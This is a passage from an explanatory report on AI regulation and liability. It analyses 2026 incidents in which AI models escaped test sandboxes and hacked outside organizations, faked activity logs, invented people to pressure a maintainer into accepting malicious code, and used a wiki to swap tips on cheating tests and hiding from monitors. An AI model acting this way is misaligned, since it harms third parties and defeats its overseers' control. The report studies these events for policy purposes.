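The best argument for relying on existing law is that regulators can apply general rules to new dangers without waiting for a legislature. These rules also don't depend on a compute threshold that goes out of date. Data security is a good precedent. Congress never passed a general law requiring American companies to secure their customers' data, so the FTC treated very poor security as an unfair practice. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham.

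A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Because the injury need only be likely, the FTC can act before anyone gets hurt. It could argue that testing a model that is skilled at hacking without proper containment is an unfair practice, and ask a court to stop the tests.

Vergnolle asks whether adding new provisions, such as the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026, is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. X already had a duty to assess Grok before launching it. If X ignored that duty, a second one might not have helped without enforcement.

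Both arguments are convincing for harms that existing law already recognizes, such as sexual images of children or leaks of personal data. They are much weaker for catastrophic risks, because rulings can take years. Hackers first broke into Wyndham's systems in 2008, and a court took until 2015 to rule that the FTC could act. Customers can recover from a stolen card number despite that delay, but a pandemic would be over long before a court ruled.

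Better enforcement also can't make up for missing information. A regulator has to know that a model is dangerous before it can call the developer's conduct unfair or restrict exports, but apart from the DSA's limited duty, none of these laws requires a developer to find out whether its model is dangerous. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted because another company had warned it about Anthropic's models, which were already on the market.

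## Why are these rules considered weak, and what did the AI hacking incidents of 2026 show?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems and took over a public website during training and tests. US law didn't require either company to tell the public, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the most serious case to the state. Critics who already thought the rules were weak could now cite real accidents. Defenders of light rules can also cite these incidents, because the damage was limited and the companies disclosed much of it themselves.

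### Who was harmed, and who found out

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers, but they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July that they had also used four accounts on four other online services. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

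Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own models were responsible, and it told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and posting on an improvised message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know about the board.

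OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and kept attacking after it recognized that the target was real. In another, a model put harmful code online that ran on 15 real systems, and the model took a security company's credentials. In the third, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

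The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic found them on July 24, began notifying the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident was different because the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. In 10 of 122 test runs in late July, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its findings in early August. It found no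 resulting real-world harm.

In an earlier incident that was the last to become public, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly dormant German wiki about programming, to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). This harmed the wiki's moderators, who had to delete the pages while an agent posted a way around the deletions. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but said nothing publicly until the day after a news report in September (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Days later, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

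### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the hack to California

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the hack clearly doesn't fit three of them.

| Branch of the definition | What happened | Met? |
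|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt, so it doesn't matter what the agents reached inside OpenAI | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
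| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents exchanged secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

The fourth branch of California's AI law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in saying that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents had also started their first secret message board in May, during training rather than during that test.

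OpenAI could answer that its agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to disable its monitoring, and that cheating doesn't show an increased risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes the second argument awkward. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but it isn't the only possible reading of the statute. If the state reads the exclusion broadly, a developer could catch its models deceiving it in almost any test and not have to report it.

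The other incidents fit the definition less well. Anthropic's models injured nobody and didn't deceive Anthropic. In the British test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive an outside project's maintainer, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The wiki episode comes closest, since agents there shared advice on evading monitors. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that none of the US transparency laws passed so far would cover these events. New York and Illinois use California's list of incidents, so their laws won't close the gap in January.

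Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the OpenAI hack. He is probably right. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. It did not require that anyone had already been hurt. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower law to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a developer's payroll records, but it is a poor reason to leave out an attack by the developer's own models.

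### Did EU law require a report?

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on actual harm. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have physically hurt anyone or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and copying data may not count as serious harm to property. The best argument that the incidents had to be reported may rest on the part of the definition that covers fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the stolen data included personal details of people there, the break-ins may have led to a breach of EU privacy law.

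Companies have little official help with this question. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition but covers only high-risk AI systems and explicitly excludes reports about general-purpose models. The Commission has since published a reporting template for those models and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

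OpenAI and Anthropic have a clearer duty under the Code of Practice, which both signed, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. If the five days began when each company identified its models' role, OpenAI had until July 25 and Anthropic until July 29. A Commission official said on July 31 that both had informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, and if these first contacts counted as reports, OpenAI met the deadline and Anthropic either met it or missed it by at most a day.

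The wiki episode is harder to classify, because anyone could edit the site, so the agents didn't need to break in. OpenAI filed an incident report anyway. The Commission confirmed this in September but wouldn't say when it had received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and the agents had used the wiki in the spring.

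The EU's wording on near misses is hardly better than California's, but the EU still received reports. This was probably because of the Code, together with the prospect of fines and a regulator that was already in regular contact with both companies. By contrast, when two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, the company refused to answer, according to Ryan.

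### Can a developer be guilty of hacking if its model did it?

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably have broken that law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done it, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

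It is hard to identify anyone who intended the access. OpenAI's engineers told the models to break into test machines that OpenAI controlled, which is legal, but didn't tell them to attack Hugging Face. Courts can attribute an employee's intentions to a company, but a model is not an employee or a legal person, and extending the rule to software would be a large step. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable under the Act when an autonomous agent does the hacking.

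Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if they focused on what the company knew. Someone who keeps running a program while practically certain that it will break into strangers' computers can hardly call the break-ins unintended. OpenAI had a warning in May, but its staff had only seen agents reach the internet, not attack another company. That looks like carelessness, or at most recklessness, and the offense requires more. The argument will be stronger against a developer that runs similar tests without proper containment after July 2026, because the industry now knows what can happen.

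The Act also lets victims sue (Alston & Bird, 2026), but they would again have to prove an intentional violation. It bars suits for the negligent design of software, and a developer would surely try to attribute its model's behavior to negligent design. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think victims would most likely rely on ordinary negligence law instead.

British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers some reckless damage, but only if the person knew that the act was unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm by hacking. Such an offense would fit these incidents better, although "release" doesn't accurately describe a model that got out of a test.

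California's attorney general avoided the problem by suing OpenAI under the state's older civil laws, under which the state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

### How people propose to fix the reporting rules

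In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed that law. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) sent the state a letter asking readers to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation. According to the commentator Goryachev, by August 2026 OpenAI's policy staff were calling for "reverse federalism", in which states act because there is no federal safety law.

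A company that asks for regulation after an accident may want to repair its reputation or burden competitors that haven't yet had to disclose anything, though neither motive would make the request wrong. OpenAI also promised a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, in which a model doesn't do what people intended, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. Johnston replied that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should expand the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it.

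Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but their bill might not cover it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models escaped during such testing. The draft was dated July 13, before anyone had announced the break-in, so the sponsors may not have revised it.

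The exemption for testing makes sense while a test stays inside the developer's own systems, because testers try to provoke bad behavior and reporting every success would overwhelm the regulator. This reason no longer applies once a model reaches someone else's computer. A simple fix would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system or escapes its containment, even if this happens during a test and nobody is injured. This rule would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close to it, because it counts any loss of control. Covering the wiki episode would require slightly broader wording, since those agents used a site that was open to everyone.

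### Why critics call the rules weak

A more basic criticism than missing incident reports is that developers mostly assess themselves. OpenAI decided how to isolate its models and which safeguards to switch off. SB 53 leaves such choices to the company, and no outsider had to approve them. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also says that its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests.

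Outsiders can verify little of what companies say. After the break-in, OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research but set the terms. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI's staff had seen trouble in May and its agents were still breaking into its own systems on July 19. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The review was still useful and produced findings unflattering to OpenAI, but the public learned much more about the agents' actions than about those of OpenAI's managers.

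Most of the rules barely cover internal use, and the research model that led the attack was never going to be sold. A power to block releases, which critics most often ask for, would therefore not have prevented the attack. This limits what they can conclude from the incidents.

Governments depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, so nobody else was likely to report them. In July, KQED observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that other companies might have had failures without disclosing them. By September, Mission Local had also reported an incident at Meta. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

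### What the fines mean for a company with $50 billion in revenue

For a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million is

$1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.00002, or 0.002 percent of revenue.

The EU's maximum of 3 percent is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

which is 1,500 times as much.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
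| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.00004% | 13 seconds |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

A fine deters a company that weighs only money if the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose this developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model a few weeks early. California's fine wouldn't deter it even if a penalty were certain. The EU's would if the company thought it had more than about a 7 percent chance of paying the full amount ($100 million ÷ $1.5 billion).

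Companies care about more than fines. OpenAI faced no fine, but it says that its work after the break-in came "at significant cost", and it delayed frontier research. Customers, investors and courts can all punish a company more than California can under SB 53. The fines matter most for violations that outsiders never hear about, but those are also the least likely to bring a penalty.

California would have imposed no penalty for failing to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the state found no duty to report it. The EU's fines may not apply either. The Commission couldn't fine model developers until August 2, after the break-ins had ended, so a company could argue that the power doesn't apply to what happened in July.

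### How drugs and aircraft compare

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. The company first runs laboratory and animal tests, then trials on progressively larger groups of people. The FDA then reviews the results, usually for about ten months to a year, and can refuse approval. The company has the burden of proof, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. Under American AI law, a developer can still release a model when the results are unclear.

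The 2026 incidents are more usefully compared with drug trials. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, and the agency can put the trial on hold. During the trial, the company must report any unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days. These rules exist because testing a drug can hurt people before anyone sells it. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims showed that testing a model can also hurt outsiders.

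Aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new design, and need its permission even to fly a prototype. Reporting rules are also far stricter for aircraft than for AI. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. They must also notify it if an aircraft does more than $25,000 of damage to other property. SB 53's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, 40,000 times as high.

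The safety board decides what to investigate and can demand evidence. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, but the United States does lack a public body whose job is to investigate AI accidents and publish what went wrong.

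A licensing system, like a disclosure law, can fail to ensure safety if the regulator relies on companies to assess their own products and supply information. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing had not fully explained a flight-control system that contributed to both crashes.

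AI is also harder to license than drugs or aircraft. A drug has a stated use, and a trial can show whether patients taking it do better than patients who aren't. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear and then bend one until it breaks. No comparable test shows that a foundation model is safe, partly because nobody can list all its uses. Many leading models also stay at the frontier for less time than a ten-month review would take. Rules for containing a dangerous test are easier to write, because an inspector can check whether a test machine has internet access without knowing everything the model can do.

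### The case for light rules

Defenders of light rules base their case on this lack of knowledge. Ball argues that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that society will have to solve these problems piece by piece. He thinks a central regulator would be slow to adapt and might settle on one approach before anyone knows which works. He would rather the government authorize several private bodies that compete to find good methods of oversight. Developers who chose to join would get some legal protection.

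Early rules can also lock in mistakes. A legislature that regulated in 2023 might have required companies to run as many tests for dangerous abilities as possible, as most safety experts wanted. The 2026 incidents happened during such tests, so a law that required more tests but not containment could have caused more break-ins. Once companies have built departments around a rule and auditors earn a living from checking compliance, the rule is hard to remove even after people find out it doesn't help.

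Another concern is that compliance costs can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year in lawyers, auditors and paperwork. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but 5 percent for one that brings in $100 million. A rule meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore leave them with fewer competitors. Ball also warns that as technology improves, a threshold set for today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. California's legislature took this concern seriously when it raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the California State Assembly analysis attributes to opponents' objections.

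Supporters of disclosure laws add that these laws are an inexpensive way to get the evidence needed to write better rules. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Harsher rules might reduce what governments learn, because a company that expects a large fine for every accident has a reason to look less carefully for accidents.

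### How both sides do against the incidents

The incidents support the defenders in one important way. OpenAI published a detailed account, and nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that nobody else had noticed. Neither company did so because an American statute required it. The disclosures let other developers check their own tests for the same faults. If OpenAI had been punished severely for its first announcement, Anthropic might not have disclosed its break-ins.

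The British incident also complicates the critics' case. The AI Security Institute is a government body with no product to sell and some of the world's best testers, yet it gave models internet access without monitoring designed to catch them misusing it. It admits it was too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with weaker models. If expert public testers made that mistake, an ordinary regulator might well have approved OpenAI's sandbox.

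The wiki episode suggests otherwise. OpenAI did not disclose it for weeks, while Congress, regulators and the public were trying to understand a very similar incident at the company. The argument that disclosure builds knowledge holds only if companies disclose embarrassing incidents, and the public learned of this one from journalists and volunteer researchers. SB 53 also seems unlikely to supply the evidence for later laws when the state received no report on the most informative accident of the law's first year. Even the Carnegie Endowment report that supports SB 53 recommends that California make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

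The break-ins weakened the claim that the risks are too hypothetical to regulate. Eight members of Congress from California used the word "hypothetical" in a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the break-ins that they didn't regret it, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. That is a reasonable view about who should act, but Congress still hadn't passed a law to do so.

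The defenders' points about uncertainty and cost remain strong against a full licensing system. They are much weaker against a duty to report escapes and break-ins, which requires no theory of what makes a model safe and costs a company almost nothing if it has none to report. They are also weaker against a duty to monitor and contain tests of models that are good at hacking. OpenAI adopted stricter versions of both measures within weeks of the break-in, so they were evidently practical. Even Ball, who opposes a central regulator, favors overseeing whole companies, and a rule with that scope would have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

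## How does tort law apply to a company that builds or releases a model?

Tort law lets people sue over wrongful injuries. In the United States, state judges have developed most of it case by case, and its basic rules apply to everyone from drivers to drug makers. An injured person can therefore sue an AI developer without waiting for a legislature to act. Since 2024 a growing number of people have done so, mostly over suicides and killings that followed long conversations with a chatbot. Nearly all these suits are at an early stage, so the main questions about developers' liability are still open.

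An injured person might rely on negligence, products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, or vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only one that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, although most scholars of AI liability would prefer one of the others.

### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a man wants to poison a colleague. A chatbot tells him what to use and how to hide it in a drink. The chatbot's developer knew from tests that users could easily get around the filter on such requests, but released the model anyway. The colleague survives with permanent kidney damage and sues the developer. She has never used the chatbot and has no contract with the company, but negligence law doesn't require either. She has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her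 injury.

Duty means the developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like her. Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally has this duty. But here another person committed the crime. Judges sometimes rule that a business has no duty to guard against its customers' wrongdoing, because otherwise ordinary commerce would be too risky. For example, car dealers don't have to find out whether a buyer has a valid license. The developer would compare itself to the car dealer, and the colleague would reply that a car dealer doesn't help the buyer plan the crash.

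In a similar case in federal court in Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Breach means that the developer didn't take reasonable care. American courts often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due if

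cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

If a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a 1 percent chance of $5 billion in harm, it prevents an expected $50 million in harm (0.01 × $5 billion). That is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves it out commits a breach.

The comparison depends on how much of the risk the safeguard removes. If it only lowered the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, it would prevent $15 million in expected harm (0.003 × $5 billion), which is less than its $20 million cost. Costs to other people count too. If the safeguard also blocked useful answers to doctors and chemists worth $40 million, its full cost would be $60 million, and a developer could reasonably leave it out. Ramakrishnan defends negligence largely because it includes benefits like these, which go to society and not to the developer.

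The probability of disaster is the hard part to estimate. If one expert witness puts it at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent, the expected harm is either $50 million or $500,000, and nobody has enough experience with such disasters to say who is right. Juries usually ask what a reasonable developer would have done rather than calculate expected harm, and in the poisoning case the company's own test results would probably be the best evidence against it.

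Industry practice, including what companies promise in their safety frameworks, is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question, so the developer couldn't win just by showing that its competitors had equally poor filters. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the owners lost.

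Causation has two parts. The colleague has to show that she wouldn't have been hurt if the developer had been careful. The developer would argue that the man could have found the same information with a search engine, and for a common poison this might be a good argument. She also has to show that the link between the carelessness and the injury is close enough. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks that link, but not when the conduct was careless because it created the danger of such a crime. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that causation will decide most negligence claims of this kind and that the answers will depend heavily on the facts.

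Kidney damage plainly meets the injury requirement. If the chatbot had instead helped the man drain her savings account, her claim would have been much weaker, because negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial losses.

### Is a model a product?

Products liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue without proving that the company was careless. A product may be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because its design is unsafe, or because its warnings are inadequate. Liability for manufacturing errors is strict. For designs, courts ask whether the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers, so the poisoned colleague might be able to bring a claim.

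These rules exist partly because outsiders can't see how a manufacturer works. In a 1944 case before California's highest court, about a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that injured people can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process and can rarely identify what went wrong. This is even more true of people injured by a foundation model.

Products liability applies only to products, and courts have usually treated software as a service. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the question. Google argued in a California suit in May 2026 that products liability does not suit a chatbot's constantly changing outputs, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

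In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that the company's app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). The company had argued that the app was software and not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The judge's distinction follows older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that mushroom hunters poisoned after relying on an encyclopedia couldn't use products liability against its publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product.

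The distinction between ideas and design choices works well for something like a missing age check, but is much harder to apply to a model's answers. When a chatbot explains how to poison someone, the explanation is an idea, but the chatbot gave it because of how the developer trained and filtered the model. A court could reasonably classify the answer as either an idea or the result of a design choice.

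Ramakrishnan also worries that products liability focuses a jury on the finished product and what consumers want from it, rather than on the company's procedures and the strangers who might get hurt. For example, a test based on consumers' expectations could undervalue a strict filter that customers may find annoying but that mainly protects people who never use the model.

### Strict and vicarious liability

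A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage however careful it was. Courts apply this strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities that are uncommon and remain very risky despite reasonable care. The law professors Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson have proposed extending it to advanced AI. An injured person would then not have to show what the developer did wrong, which is a big advantage when the company holds the evidence.

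The main difficulty is misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under a fully general strict liability rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though it only provided good lessons, and so might withhold them from everyone. This objection is convincing against a rule that covers ordinary teaching and coding. It is less convincing against a narrow rule that covers, for example, tests of a model's hacking abilities, which directly benefit few outsiders.

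Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. A developer is already responsible, for example, for the negligence of an engineer who leaves a test environment connected to the internet. Some scholars would treat a model like an employee, so that the company would also pay for the model's "torts". But a model isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a tort. A court would also have to decide what counts as reasonable behavior for a machine that is better than any human at some tasks but worse than a child at others.

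These differences matter most when a model causes harm without a sale. Products liability generally requires commercial distribution, so Ramakrishnan finds that it would exclude models a company uses only internally, stolen models, and many open-weight releases. The table's answers on abnormally dangerous activities and vicarious liability assume that courts extend those rules to AI.

| How the harm happens | Negligence | Products liability | Abnormally dangerous activity | Vicarious liability for the model |
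|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from internal use or testing | Yes, if containment was careless | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| A thief takes the weights and misuses the model | Yes, if security was careless | No | Possibly | Unlikely, since the thief runs the model |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | Yes, if the release was careless | Often no, if the download was free | Possibly | Unlikely, since the developer doesn't run it |

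Where negligence law applies, an injured person can bring a claim but won't necessarily win. With an open-weight model, they would have to show that a reasonable developer would have withheld the weights, and the developer could argue that many people benefit from their release.

### The lawsuits so far

The first major test was a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself, allegedly after becoming obsessed with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, and kept Google and the app's founders in the case. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

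At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a claim. Garcia would still have had to prove her case, but in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and four related ones. The settlement ended any chance of an appeals court reviewing Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but don't have to.

The most closely watched cases are now against OpenAI. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies causing his death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Those facts would help OpenAI on causation but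 less on breach, because a jury could wonder why the system didn't end the conversations after so many warnings.

First County Bank v. OpenAI, filed that December, is closer to the imagined poisoning because the victim was not the person talking to the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

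Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court over his suicide. Both suits include claims of negligence and strict liability, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI argued that the two were too similar to run at the same time, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable. Courthouse News reported that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one.

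In February 2026 a California judge brought together twelve suits in San Francisco, including Raine and First County Bank. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes their shared allegations: ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination lets one judge handle the common questions before trial, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all the cases.

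More families have sued since. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported in December that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. By then, no trial, verdict or appeal on liability had been reported in the coordinated cases.

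Courts can sometimes act before anyone is physically hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge quickly ordered the company to keep it blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). An order like this is possible when a particular person knows she is in danger, which is rarely the case before a cyberattack or a pandemic.

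OpenAI has also won a defamation case, brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that it had been neither negligent nor malicious and that nobody could reasonably take the output as fact. The court emphasized ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers, according to the University of Florida's *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. A disclaimer is a much better defense when a chatbot tells a false story about someone than when it gives instructions for suicide, because the instructions can do harm even if the user knows that the chatbot makes mistakes.

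In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco over that year's hacking incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order under California's unfair competition law, not tort damages. Tort law would be an awkward fit because the complaint's examples involve intrusion and disruption more than physical injury.

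### Free speech and Section 230

Developers have argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars many of these claims. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that Character Technologies made this its first argument in *Garcia*. Some precedent supported the argument, such as a 1988 decision in which a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for a young man's suicide.

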